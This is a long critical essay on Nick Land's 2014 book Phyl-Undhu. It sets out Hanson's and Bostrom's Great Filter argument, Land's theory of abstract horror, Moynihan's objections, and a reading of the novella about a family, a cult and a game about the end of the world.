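# Nick Land's Phyl-Undhu and the Great Filter

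## The Great Filter argument and the book Land built on it

*Phyl-Undhu: Abstract Horror, Exterminator* is a short book by the English philosopher Nick Land, published by Time Spiral Press in 2014. It combines a horror novella with essays on the Great Filter. *The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), uses that name for whatever makes it very rare for dead matter to become a visible, expanding civilization. It proposes the filter as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the many places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Land made horror out of an argument that Hanson and the writers who followed him used to judge how much danger humanity is in.

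### From Fermi's question to Hanson's filter

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where the extraterrestrials were. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) counted about 100 billion stars in our galaxy and about as many galaxies in the observable universe, with many planetary systems much older than ours. He estimated that self-copying robotic probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of light speed they might take twenty million years, which is still a short time given that some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Yet nobody has come, and when Bostrom wrote, nearly fifty years of searching had found no signal.

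Hanson treated this absence as data, and his argument starts from how life expands. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and it takes only a few members of a species to open a new one. So a civilization should spread even if most of its members prefer to stay home, provided some are free to leave. Even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run better computers, and copies elsewhere in case of a local disaster. Hanson gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to expand outward at near the speed of light within a million years.

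Expansion on that scale ought to show. Solar collectors in orbit around a star would change its light, and more advanced colonists might enclose stars or take them apart. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, and simple lifeless physics accounts very well for the planets, stars and galaxies they do see. Hanson also considered a nastier possibility, that someone sends out probes to find and destroy other life. He doubted it, because such probes would do better if they also colonized the systems they visited, and then we would see the colonies. (The idea is worth remembering, since Land's essay "Exterminator" treats the filter as a hunter.)

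Somewhere, then, the path from a star to a colonized universe must be very hard to complete. Hanson's best guess at the path, which he did not mean as a complete list, has nine steps:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
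8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonization

If each of these steps had a one in ten chance, the billion trillion stars of the visible universe would still yield about a trillion expanding civilizations. Since we see none, one or more of the steps must be far less likely than that. The improbability could be spread over several steps. Hanson calculated that eleven steps averaging a one in a hundred chance would be enough, because together they come to one chance in ten billion trillion.

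The core of this fits on one line:

N × p(early) × p(late) ≲ 1

Here N is the number of suitable planets, p(early) is the chance that such a planet produces a civilization like ours, and p(late) is the chance that a civilization like ours becomes visible across space. Their product is the expected number of visible civilizations. Hanson's appendix has a more careful version, an integral over all the places and times from which an expansion could have reached us, and he concludes that this integral cannot be much more than one. The bound is one rather than zero because, if planets succeed or fail independently, an expected number of one still leaves about a 37 percent chance of an empty sky. With an expected number of ten, the chance is about one in 22,000.

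If there are 10 billion suitable planets and the early chance is 1 in 10 billion, the first two terms multiply to one, so p(late) can have any value and humanity's future is open. This is an early filter, with the hardest step behind us. If the early chance is instead 1 in 1,000, about 10 million civilizations have reached our stage, and the silence means that p(late) must be 1 in 10 million or less. This is a late filter, with the hardest step still to come. Both cases would produce the same silence, so we cannot tell them apart by looking at the sky. Given that silence, every reason to think that intelligent life arises easily is also a reason to think that it does not last, or at least never gets far.

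In a mailing-list post, *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) put our chance of starting a wave of colonization at 1 in 10 to the 20th power if the filter lies ahead, and called this "a truly terrifying prospect". In his 1998 paper, he thought most of the filter probably lies behind us, in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he believed we understand least. Even so, the sample accounting in the paper's conclusion gives humanity only about a one percent chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization.

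### Why our own existence proves so little

Bostrom argues that the emergence of intelligent life on Earth, the one planet we have studied closely, does not show that such life is common, because Earth is not a random sample. Whether intelligent life arises on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it arose. Both hypotheses predict what we observe, provided that, if such life is that rare, there are enough planets for it to be likely to arise on a few of them. The observation therefore cannot favour one hypothesis over the other. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

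A subtler version of the reply looks at timing. Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, and the later steps followed at intervals that do not look absurdly long. Hanson met this with a model of lock-picking. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error, and the locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each. Nearly every attempt fails. Hanson calculated what the rare successes look like:

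| Dials on the lock | Expected time to open it | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, yet both take about fourteen minutes in the successful runs, because a run in which either took much longer would not have finished within the hour. The hour stands for the period in which a planet can support life, and the locks stand for evolutionary steps that proceed by trial and error. A species that looks back on a completed sequence will find its hard steps spread out over the available time, whether the odds against each were a thousand to one or a trillion to one.

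Hanson compared this with the fossil record and, after several corrections for changes in the environment, arrived at roughly seven to nine hard steps with a typical spacing of 0.3 billion years. He acknowledged that the fit is loose. In the lock example, the time left over at the end also averages fourteen minutes, so the model predicts that Earth has about 0.3 billion habitable years left, which astronomers can check.

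Hanson's model also limits one of Bostrom's tests. Bostrom looked for steps that happened only once and took very long after their preconditions were in place. His example of an excellent candidate is the move from simple cells to complex ones with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years. In Hanson's model, a long delay is good evidence that a step was hard but almost no evidence of how hard it was, and the size of p(early) depends on how hard it was. Bostrom granted that evolutionary biologists cannot yet calculate p(early).

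### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

Bostrom had already drawn the practical conclusion in a 2007 essay for BBC radio, *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope*, and *Where Are They?* makes the case more fully. He hopes that the search for life on other worlds finds nothing. He thinks that a fossil on Mars, which would thrill most people, could be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

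He reasons that if almost every civilization at our stage fails, we should expect to fail too, because we have no reason to think we are luckier than the rest. So we should hope that the filter is early. The origin of life is one of the best candidates for an early filter, since as far as anyone knows it happened only once, possibly after hundreds of millions of years of chance reactions. If life had arisen twice, independently, around one ordinary star, it must have arisen millions of times in the galaxy. The origin of life would then be too common to be the filter, and the improbable step would have to be a different one.

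The kind of life found matters because each kind rules out a different stretch of the path as the filter's location. Suppose, for illustration, that the early chance of 1 in 10 billion combines a 1 in 10 million chance of life starting with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the first cell leading to a technological species. If a Martian microbe showed that life starts almost wherever it can, the first factor would drop out. The early chance would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the upper limit on p(late) would fall from certainty to 1 in 10 million. Complex cells, sex and many-celled bodies could still be barriers in our past. A vertebrate fossil would rule out most of those too, and the limit would fall toward 1 in 10 billion.

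These inferences hold only if Martian life arose independently of ours. Hanson pointed out that if life began on one of the two planets and travelled to the other, the discovery would teach us little about how easily life begins. Finding Mars lifeless would be only modestly reassuring, because, as Bostrom allowed, there may be a severe filter in our past and another in our future.

Bostrom also set a strict test for a late filter, and this part of his essay bears most directly on Land. The filter must stop virtually every civilization, not just be likely to kill us, because a single survivor could fill the galaxy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail this test because some species would get lucky. The fall of empires also fails, because a dark age of a thousand years would matter little to a species with a billion-year head start. A late filter would therefore have to be an existential catastrophe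 that occurs with great regularity, meaning an event that ends a species or permanently destroys its long-term prospects. Bostrom thought the most likely source was a technology that nearly all advanced civilizations discover and that ruins nearly all of them. Later writers have disputed the estimates and the premises, but the argument was circulating in this form when Land took it up.

By then the idea had spread well beyond futurist circles. Urbanomic, a small press that also publishes Land's work, reprinted *Where Are They?* in the fifth volume of its journal *Collapse*. Centauri Dreams (2013), a website about interstellar flight, explained Hanson's filter to its readers the year before *Phyl-Undhu* came out.

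### Nick Land

Hanson and Bostrom wanted people to take more care, which has never been Land's aim. Born in 1962, he wrote a doctorate at the University of Essex on Martin Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl and then taught philosophy at Warwick. There, in 1995, he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed philosophy with computer culture, fiction and the occult. Vincent Le, a philosopher who has written a book on Land, gives this outline in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026). Le thinks Land's changing positions all share one motive, to attack human self-importance by confronting people with the certainty of their extinction. From about 1993 Land thought that capitalism, by building machines more intelligent than we are, would do this better than any revolution. The critic Benjamin Noys later coined the word "accelerationism" for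 the wish to push capitalism to its extreme, a label that became attached to Land. Land left Warwick in the late 1990s, suffered a kind of breakdown, and moved to Shanghai. In the new century he and the blogger Curtis Yarvin became leading writers of neoreaction, a movement of the online right that rejects democracy.

His readership has grown a great deal since. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen named Land a "patron saint" of his techno-optimism, that Land debated the Russian far-right thinker Aleksandr Dugin in October 2025, and that a guest on Tucker Carlson's show spent much of an episode on him that same month. Andreessen's choice is odd because, as Le notes, he believes that capital and technology work for us, while Land expects them to dispose of us. D'Ancona also describes Land's "race realism", his belief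 that ethnic groups differ on average in their traits, and calls such ideas repellent. Academic interest in Land continues too. In December 2026, Legal Theory Blog's *Rawlinson on Nick Land’s Transcendental-Materialist Jurisprudence* (2026) announced a new paper on what his philosophy implies for law.

### The book

*Phyl-Undhu* dates from Land's Shanghai years. It came out as an e-book around December 2014, judging by The Electric Philosopher's *Phyl-Undhu by Nick Land* (2015), a blog review from a year later. The reviewer passes on a friend's suggestion that the title puns on "file under". Urbanomic's author page, *Nick Land*, lists the book as fiction alongside *Chasm*, his second horror novella, which followed in 2015. Most of the book is fiction, but the reviewer also mentions several articles, without naming them, reprinted from Land's blog, Xenosystems.

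"Exterminator" in the subtitle refers to the essay on the Great Filter. Le cites this essay as "On the exterminator" in *Philosophy's Dark Heir*, a scholarly article on Land's fiction. "Abstract Horror" is Land's term for horror that presents the unknown as unknown and never turns it into a monster one could describe. It may also be the title of one of the reprinted pieces, though the review does not make this clear.

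The filter also appears in the novella, where a father lectures on it and his daughter plays an immersive game that has begun to frighten the people around her. The Electric Philosopher reads the game as a proposal that a late filter might be simulated worlds, which technological civilizations find richer than the real one, enter, and never leave. Hanson had considered such civilizations in 1998 and expected them to spread across the stars anyway, in search of power for their computers.

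## Land's essays: the filter as a threat that cannot be pictured

Land began writing about the filter after Samo Burja, a writer on how institutions rise and decay, suggested on Twitter that the silence of the galaxy was an undeveloped subject for horror. Land agreed and took it up on his blog Xenosystems in *Abstract Horror (Note-1)*, a post of six short paragraphs that the Libertarian Alliance reposted in December 2013.

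Land starts from Fermi's question and credits Bostrom with showing that the silence suggests a Great Filter. The name and the argument were Hanson's, and Bostrom had drawn out what they meant for Mars. In Land's summary, either chemistry makes it hard for life to begin, or the filtering comes later and still lies ahead of us. This leaves out every step between the first cell and a species with telescopes. A galaxy full of bacteria could be silent because complex cells rarely evolve, and then the hardest step would be behind us. Land writes, "A galaxy teeming with life is a horror story," but this is much truer if that life is like us than if it is microbial.

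Land adds that if we could picture the calamity ahead, it would be an object of terror. Nuclear war is terrible in this sense because we know roughly what it would look like. We cannot picture the filter, only infer that something stops civilizations. Land thinks it might lie in our genes, in ecology, in hidden laws of technological development or in the space between the stars. He calls it a "shapeless threat" and places it in the Outside, his word for reality beyond what human thought can grasp. It counts as abstract horror because we have reason to believe in it but cannot describe it.

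Some critics of Gothic fiction use "terror" and "horror" the other way round. *Night of the Living Night* (2019), an essay on horror films in Bright Wall/Dark Room, quotes the scholar Devendra Varma, for whom terror is an intangible dread and horror is a cruder display of something revolting. Land's abstract horror is close to what Varma calls terror.

Land also claims that the filter becomes more probable "in strict proportion to the vitality of the cosmos". The probability does rise, but not in proportion. Suppose a thousand civilizations have reached our stage and we still see no sign of any of them. A civilization like ours then has at most about a one in a thousand chance of becoming visible. If the number is ten thousand, the limit falls to one in ten thousand. The chance of getting through shrinks in proportion, but the chance of failing rises only from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent.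 The argument also doesn't support Land's closing remark that we shall meet the filter "soon". The hard step could fall at any time before our descendants start to colonize the galaxy, and Hanson allowed a million years for that.

### From the post to "Exterminator"

The essay came out in *Phyl-Undhu* the following year, on pages 84 to 92 according to *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism* by Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and the most thorough critic of Land on this subject. Le cites the essay for several of Land's best-known lines on the filter, including the one about the galaxy teeming with life. All of those lines already appear word for word in the Xenosystems post, as does a phrase about "statistical-cosmological vindication" that Moynihan also attributes to the essay.

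The most likely explanation is that Land worked much of the post into "Exterminator". Both scholars may instead have treated two neighbouring pieces as one, since the book reprints blog articles, possibly including one called "Abstract Horror". Either way, the core of the argument dates from 2013.

Moynihan quotes three phrases from the essay that do not appear in the post. Land calls the filter a "hunter that drives to extinction" and the "archetype of horroristic ontology", and he writes of its "mythological expression in the hunter". Le quotes a further sentence, about an artificial intelligence encountering the filter. These quotations are second-hand and lack their surrounding text, so any reading of them is tentative. Ontology is the philosophical study of what exists, and Land seems to mean that the filter is the model case of something we can infer exists without knowing anything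 about what it is.

The hunter developed from the post, which ends with the unknown condensing into a "shapeless, predatory thing". Earlier in the post, Land was more careful and put the word "thing" in quotation marks. Dropping them in the last paragraph matters because Hanson's filter is the total improbability of a long path and need not be a thing at all. Civilizations could fail at different steps for unrelated reasons, and the sky would look the same. Bostrom suspected that a late filter would have a single main source, but he needed a further argument to support this.

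Hanson had doubted that literal hunters exist, and the word "mythological" suggests that Land did not mean his own hunter literally either.

### What Land means by abstract horror

The theory behind this goes back to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant held that by the time we experience anything, our minds have already placed it in space and time and sorted it into causes and effects. We cannot know the thing-in-itself, which is the thing as it is apart from that sorting. Kant compared the knowable world to an island of truth in a stormy ocean, and he warned against sailing off in search of more land.

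As Le recounts, the young Land objected that Kant insisted on something beyond appearances and then gave up the right to say anything about it. Land wanted to explore what lay beyond them, and he approached it through death. Because no mind can grasp death from the inside, he saw it as the point where thought meets something it did not arrange.

Land found support in Kant's account of the sublime, the feeling we get before a storm or a mountain range, which is partly a sense that we are tiny and could easily be killed. Kant thought that this feeling ends by showing us how far our reason stands above nature. Land kept the smallness and the danger but rejected the consolation. The Great Filter understandably appealed to him, since the empty sky makes us feel tiny and Hanson's inference suggests that we are in danger.

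By 2015 Land had turned these ideas into a programme for fiction, the "Manifesto for an Abstract Literature". The Electric Philosopher (2015), reviewing *Chasm*, describes it as an appendix to that novella, and Le quotes from it at length. Fiction deals in events that never happened, Land argues, so it is the natural medium for what is absent or unknown. He thinks painters such as Jackson Pollock and Mark Rothko achieved real abstraction while novelists lagged behind. Writers should now try "to make an object of the unknown, as the unknown". Their method would be apophatic, a word from theology for describing God only by what God is not. (The evidence for the filter is already of this kind, since it consists of visitors who have not come and signals that nobody has received.)

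Land separates this project from ordinary fear, which makes us run from a particular object. "Fear nothing," he writes, "until fear sheds its concreteness, and nothing switches its sign." The first two words sound like reassurance, but by the end of the sentence "nothing" has become the thing to fear.

Most of this comes from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer of the 1920s and 1930s. Lovecraft disliked Gothic tales in which the ghost turns out to be a person playing a trick, because they leave the reader's picture of the world intact. In his own stories, a confident scholar typically follows the evidence to something he cannot describe without losing his mind. The narrator of "The Call of Cthulhu" puts humanity on a "placid island of ignorance" in black seas, and he dreads the day when someone pieces our scattered knowledge together. The image resembles Kant's island, except that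 the truth lies in the sea around it. What the narrator dreads is also much like what Hanson did with astronomy, biology and probability. Le judges that Land's abstract horror largely repeats Lovecraft, but that Land does something new by using it as a way of doing philosophy.

Land takes his examples of monsters from film. The T-1000 in *Terminator 2* is made of liquid metal and can take the shape of other people. The creature in John Carpenter's *The Thing* (1982) appears only as a distorted version of its victims, so no shot could show it as it is. Land adds the creature in *Alien* as it bursts out of a crewman's chest, although the film later spoils the effect by showing the whole animal. These monsters borrow the shape of their prey, he writes, and what the audience sees "is only how they hunt". This is probably the best clue to the hunter in "Exterminator". We can know a thing with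 no shape of its own only by what it does to others, as we know the filter only by the civilizations that are missing.

Le contrasts Land with two other philosophers who have written about horror fiction. Graham Harman thinks that Lovecraft's technique of describing things through gaps would have worked in many other genres. Eugene Thacker finds the horror in an excess of life, as with the zombie or the plague, while Land finds it in annihilation. A galaxy full of life frightens Land because it should have produced other intelligent beings, but none are there.

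### Does horror get further than philosophy?

Land claims that horror reaches the unknown, which philosophers can only pursue. Le quotes Land's conclusion that "Horror is the true end of philosophy." Land argues that a philosopher has to bring the unknown under a concept, which makes it familiar, while a horror writer can leave it unknown and let the reader feel concepts fail.

The filter is an awkward example for Land because Hanson found it without a story, using a count of stars and some multiplication. Land relies on the same arithmetic when he says that statistics have vindicated his horror.

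Land also conflates two kinds of unknown. Kant's thing-in-itself lies beyond any possible inquiry, whereas a filter ahead of us would presumably be an event with ordinary causes that we have not yet identified. Calling it shapeless describes our ignorance, which good enough research could end. Horror would then turn into terror, which is much more useful because people can prepare for a danger they can picture.

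Bostrom's test is that a late filter must stop virtually every civilization, and Land could have used it to make a better case. If the danger were easy to recognize and avoid, some careful species would have avoided it. So civilizations probably either fail to see the danger coming or see it and cannot stop it, as when rivals race toward a technology they all fear. A danger they fail to see coming would look to them, almost until the end, much as Land says the filter looks to us. That would explain why we cannot picture the filter, but it would not make the filter unknowable, and a race between rivals would be easy to picture.

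### Moynihan's objection

Moynihan thinks that people who talk about the filter in this way have made a moral mistake with a long history. For most of that history, he argues, Western thinkers could not seriously conceive of human extinction. They assumed that whatever is possible happens sooner or later, an idea called the principle of plenitude, so a species that died out would return at some other time or place. Diderot still expected humans to reappear after several hundred million years.

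The principle rested on a belief that the universe is rational and just, so people saw every disaster as some kind of judgment. Late medieval theologians accidentally undermined this belief. To exalt God's freedom to have made a different world, they denied that nature had any built-in reason, and people gradually came to see that nature might be indifferent to everything they valued.

In the 1790s the Marquis de Sade wrote that destruction is nature's law, so wiping out humanity would do nature a service. Moynihan calls this the first time anyone had described our total extinction as desirable. He also thinks Sade was less disillusioned than Sade himself believed. If nature has no values, it is neither cruel nor kind. Sade had replaced the just universe with a cruel one but kept its main assumption, that nature has values.

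On this reading, Land makes the same mistake when he treats the silent sky as a hunter. Moynihan compares this impulse to the one behind old trials of animals and lifeless objects, such as the 1522 case in which a church court at Autun summoned rats for destroying the barley.

Moynihan also argues that a catastrophe always happens to someone, so a writer who makes catastrophe the permanent condition of the cosmos needs a permanent supply of victims and cannot really imagine a universe where none remain. Sade promised that nature would create new beings to replace us. Schopenhauer, who also looked forward to the end of the human race, insisted that nothing is ever lost. As evidence against Land, Moynihan quotes *The Thirst for Annihilation*, Land's 1992 book on the French writer Georges Bataille, in which Land asks whether there is any such thing as "mere death" and describes matter resting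 for a while before it rushes back into life.

Moynihan also accuses the philosophers of catastrophe of cowardice. He thinks the idea that the Exterminator is coming whatever we do attracts them because it means nobody can hold us responsible for anything. He borrows a distinction from the psychoanalyst Michael Balint between people who cling to safety and people who are open to risk, and puts these philosophers in the first group, despite their talk of the abyss.

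His alternative also starts from Kant. He argues that values are rules by which we bind ourselves, and that we need them even to do science, because someone who saw no reason to correct a false belief would not be describing the world at all. No collection of facts can prove or refute such a rule, so finding no sign of life elsewhere cannot show that nothing matters. If the only creatures known to hold themselves to higher standards died out, the loss would be absolute, however small a part of the universe they occupied.

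Moynihan takes from Kant's successor Johann Gottlieb Fichte the idea that a mind becomes aware of its task by running into an obstacle. He wants us to treat the silence as such an obstacle, and as a call to protect intelligence and extend it on a colossal scale. He adds that people could form the idea of extinction only after they had begun to take responsibility for their own thinking, so he thinks anyone who uses the idea as an excuse from responsibility forgets where it came from.

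### How much of the objection hits Land

Several of these charges do not apply to the Xenosystems post. Land writes there that the filter means supreme ill "for us", so he does say who suffers the catastrophe. He neither calls the universe evil nor recommends extinction in the post, although Le reports that Land has elsewhere urged people to embrace their replacement by machines.

The claim that Land cannot conceive of real extinction is weaker still. It rests on a book that appeared more than twenty years before *Phyl-Undhu*, and on a quotation Moynihan assembled from three separate fragments. In that passage living matter comes back, with no promise that humanity will, and in the filter post nothing comes back. Elsewhere in his early work, Land attacked Kant's successors for trying to prove that death is impossible and accused them, in a phrase Le quotes, of "a clownish incompetence at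 death", which is very nearly Moynihan's complaint about Land.

The image of the filter as a hunter is harder to defend, because even as a figure of speech it implies pursuit and intent, and Hanson's argument contains neither. Land could answer that, as with the T-1000, we see only the hunting. But the film shows the hunting, and nobody has watched a civilization fall to the filter. If the filter is early, there may never have been any civilizations to hunt.

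Moynihan is most convincing about fatalism. Land writes of an encounter that we "ever more fatalistically expect", and he has no advice about what anyone should do. But a fatalist can reply to the summons. If the filter is late, many civilizations before us must have found the sky silent, and they failed even though some of them presumably had a thinker like Fichte.

But Land does not know that the filter is late. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it is, and that in this case our efforts are nearly hopeless. In the other 10 percent, the filter is behind us, we may be alone in the galaxy, and what we do could decide whether intelligence ever spreads through it. Our efforts matter almost entirely in the second case, so we should plan for that one. Doing so would have to be worthwhile for a one in ten chance, and with that much at stake it probably is.

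The opposing view has a difficulty too. If no fact can settle what we ought to value, then we can't infer a duty from the silence, any more than we can infer a judgment against us. Moynihan would reply that the duty comes from our own reason and that the silence only prompts us to recognize it. That is consistent, but it means we would have the same duty to protect intelligence even if the galaxy were crowded.

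More recently, Reza Negarestani, a philosopher whom Land influenced, made the broader complaint in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that Land's position "immunizes itself against reasons". This seems fair as a criticism of Land's theory of horror, since anyone who describes the unknown thing in detail has, by his definition, described something else. It is less fair to his post about the filter. There he ties the size of the threat to how much life the universe holds, so finding that other worlds are sterile would count against him.

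## The novella: a family, a cult and a game about the end of the world

Land thought horror could reach what philosophers only pursue, and the novella was his first long attempt to prove it. It opens in "dark silence beyond sleep and time", from which a speck of attention surfaces, followed by a stifled gasping. Silence is also the usual word for the lack of any sign of alien life, a subject the story has not yet raised. The scene is a nightmare of Alison Turner's, and she wakes and talks to her partner, Jack, about their daughter.

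### An argument that Simon cannot leave

Suzy has been frightening her classmates, and the school wants a meeting. Her father, Jack, isn't very worried about that, but he dislikes the game she is always playing, which "feels like it ate our daughter sometimes". The parents have avoided discussing the game until now. Le, whose article follows the plot closely, thinks Land keeps the game vague at this stage to make the reader uneasy.

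Alison is a therapist for people who want to leave cults. She normally helps clients see that their cult is ridiculous, but that doesn't work with Simon, whose cult strikes her as "too calm, too rational". Its members rely on argument alone. Simon is free to leave, but he can't stop believing their conclusions. Alison senses that he has come in "a desperate search for untruth", hoping that someone will talk him out of his beliefs. Anyone who finds Hanson's argument convincing but unpleasant is in a mild version of Simon's position.

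The cult teaches that far more information reaches us than we could survive, so our minds discard most of it and we experience only what has been "screened, sieved, filtered". It also holds that a person can communicate with the end of the universe, which it describes as a Thing and an Intelligence. Alison is most disturbed that Simon calls the Thing by the name of Suzy's imaginary friend, who takes the form of a filthy old toy octopus called Phil.

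That evening the parents see Suzy's teacher, Mr Bagley. He describes her as extremely clever more than strange, with religious ideas that few people can follow. One child has attempted suicide because of these ideas. Land then cuts to Jack lecturing on the Great Filter. Jack tells his audience that we know nothing about it except that it "efficiently exterminates all advanced civilizations". Even this goes beyond what anyone knows, since the filter may act before civilizations become advanced.

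The story now uses the word "filter" in two senses, which can be read as a single idea: the filter in our heads keeps us alive by hiding most of reality, including the filter that will kill us, and anyone who removes the first will meet the second. That would explain why the cult expects to find the end of the universe by letting the flood in. The image works well, but the two filters have little in common apart from the name, since a mind discards information and Hanson's filter is only an improbability.

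By nightfall, Jack has inferred the end of civilization from the empty sky, Simon believes in it because of his cult, and Suzy has apparently been visiting it after school. Their agreement feels like evidence, and it would be if they had reached the idea independently. But Bagley suspects that Suzy picked up her ideas at home, from a father who lectures on extinction and a mother who treats people in cults. That doesn't explain Simon's belief, though he could have heard about the Thing from one of the game's other players. Jack and Alison reject Bagley's suggestion and blame the game.

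### Inside the game

That night, Suzy catches her parents trying to guess the password. She has just woken from a dream that she can only describe as "abstract", which contained a shape that did not seem to fit into space. She warns them that the game is full of "darkness and pain", gives them the password ("phylundhu"), and goes in with them.

Jack expected a cartoon, but in the game's world the scale and style of almost everything are wrong, and there is too much of everything for it to have a purpose. Suzy thinks it is beautiful and "bigger than the world, somehow". It is also immensely old. One of its cities, Ashenzohn, has grown up around the ruins of a space elevator, a structure for lifting cargo into orbit without rockets. The Electric Philosopher hears "Ascension" in the name and finds the story's real horror in the age of this world. The ruined elevator illustrates a late filter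 well, because a species that can build one has almost left its planet, and here the survivors have settled around the wreckage.

The family walks toward a huge domed building, which Suzy says is a library. Alison recognizes it from Simon's description of an "evil tower". According to graffiti on the wall, the future belongs to the squid, and "squid" seems to mean mostly "not us". Humanoid bodies lie all around. The tower's highest spike is an artificial electrical storm. Suzy calls it the "tentacle god", which shares its name with the game, and "what we're all looking for". Most players believe they will learn from the game who they really are, but they never quite find out. This seems to Jack like a design flaw, but Suzy suggests that puzzles may matter to people even more than existence.

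Inside the library a goddess, Undhu, meets them and talks about Aristotle. Jack realizes that she is the filter. At that moment the three are back in their living room, where they read on the screen that phyl-undhu is only a game. The game then erases itself. They wonder whether they can ever get back in, and then think of a worse question, "were we ever outside?"

The novella is about existential catastrophe, but Land never shows one happening. Jack lectures on catastrophes that may have struck elsewhere. The family sees the aftermath in ruins and bodies, but when they reach the catastrophe itself, the scene cuts to the living room. Le explains the cut by saying that nobody can experience their own death. The cut also suits the filter argument, since astronomers have never watched a civilization fail and have only an empty sky as evidence.

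### How a civilization could vanish into a simulation

On the way to the tower, Jack remembers "one of the Filter theories", in which cultures are absorbed into simulations and swirl out of the universe "like dirty water down a plug". The theory assumes that a technological species learns to build convincing artificial worlds before it settles other planets. The artificial worlds keep improving while the nearby planets remain cold and airless. The Electric Philosopher suggests that people might go in out of simple decadence, or because a simulation offers more to discover and value than the natural universe, especially if interstellar travel proves prohibitively difficult.

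A fast simulation would make the choice even easier, because few people inside it would have the patience for an interstellar empire. The reviewer imagines a simulation in which a second of outside time lasts for minutes. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light, as in Bostrom's estimate, would take about 42 years to reach it. For people living sixty times faster than we do, that would feel like about 2,500 years. Sending a question by radio to a colony there and waiting for the reply would feel like another 500 years.

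The theory has the advantage of explaining the silence without requiring anyone to be wicked or careless. But Hanson's objection that simulated people would still expand to get power for their computers is strong, and they could send machines unaffected by the wait. To pass Bostrom's test, the theory would require absorption to stop virtually every civilization, including everyone in each one who could launch a probe.

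It is also unclear whether absorption into a simulation would be a catastrophe. Jack lectures on a filter that exterminates civilizations, but a civilization inside a simulation is still alive and may be very happy. If simulated lives can be as good as ours, a silent galaxy could be full of good lives. People who think a good future has to include the real universe will still see a permanent loss, but that is a disagreement about values, which astronomical observations can't settle.

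Land avoids the happy version by making the game horrible. Jack comes to suspect that it simulates the end of the world, with each level harder than the last, until all the players are dead. Food and other resources run short, the environment decays, and society breaks down. The remaining people treat each other more and more cruelly in a shrinking space. One can read this as a model of collapse in which each loss removes the means of repairing the next. For instance, hungry people stop cooperating, and then nobody maintains the irrigation.

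The levels show how a late filter could work without any single decisive disaster. Suppose that half of all civilizations survive each level. After 24 levels, about one in 17 million would be left, which is few enough to explain a silent galaxy even if ten million civilizations had reached our stage. People living through any one of those crises would have an even chance of surviving it and no particular reason to call it the Great Filter. Bostrom pointed out that a species can recover from a dark age if it has time, but in the game conditions only get worse, which may not be true of a real planet.

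Land has put two different theories into one game. In Jack's theory, absorbed cultures fade away, perhaps in comfort, while the players die of scarcity and violence. The two theories could be combined, although Jack doesn't do so, if people became so absorbed in simulating the end of the world that they neglected the real one. Suzy's remark about puzzles suggests this.

### Undhu and the unmoved mover

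Undhu introduces herself through Aristotle's God, whom she calls "the Frozen Motor". Aristotle argued that everything in motion has something else moving it, and that this chain of movers cannot go back forever, so it must begin with something that causes motion without moving. This unmoved mover is already everything it could be. Aristotle compared it to an object of love, which can set a lover in motion while staying still.

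Undhu describes her only soul as coldness and says she is "durably extinct", which leaves her with no unrealized potential. Le sees her as a reversal of Aristotle's unmoved mover, because she takes things into annihilation instead of bringing them to their full reality.

The comparison also changes Land's picture of the filter. In "Exterminator" the filter is a hunter that chases its prey, but Undhu can stay where she is because the players are all looking for her. This suits the absorption theory, since a civilization would enter its simulations willingly. It also suits Hanson's argument better than the hunter does, because the sky would be just as empty if civilizations pursued their own aims and all ended up in the same trap.

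### Le's reading, and Land's own rule

Le treats the novella as a continuation of Land's early philosophy and notes that the cult's beliefs sound much like Land's own. He thinks the game does tell its players who they are, but they expect to find a true self and so miss the answer, which is that the self is an endless maze, a fiction. More broadly, Le reads the novella as being about our growing entanglement with technology, which he thinks must end by destroying the self's inflated sense of importance.

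This accounts for the talk about identity, which would otherwise have little to do with the stars. It is less convincing as an account of the whole plot. The family comes home shaken but still recognizably a family. Suzy's remark also suggests that many players would rather keep the puzzle than have the answer Le gives them. And the collapse inside the game begins with scarce resources and a ruined environment, which a society could bring about without virtual reality.

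Land's rule was to leave the unknown unknown, and by that standard the library scene is a mistake, because the filter appears as a character who makes conversation and cites Aristotle. Even the storm outside has tentacles, which will be familiar to readers of Lovecraft. Suzy's dream of a shape that doesn't fit into space comes much closer to what Land wanted, although her use of a word from his theory to describe it is a little convenient.

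Land has a partial defence. In Le's account Undhu presents herself as an emissary, so she may be only the form the filter takes for human visitors, much as the T-1000 takes a human shape. She also tells the family that they would have to think of it as a monster and that she does not. The final question might then remove that human form, because if the family never left the game, they have met only a character in it, and what lies beyond remains unknown. The word "outside" supports this reading by recalling Land's Outside, where the family would never have been.

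The question can also have the opposite effect. If they were always inside, absorption into a simulation has already happened to them, and the filter has a definite mechanism as well as a name. The premises of Jack's lecture would also be in doubt. Whoever built the simulation might have left out the aliens, in which case he could learn nothing from an empty sky about how civilizations end. Land leaves the question open, which is probably the best way to keep his rule after Undhu has broken it.

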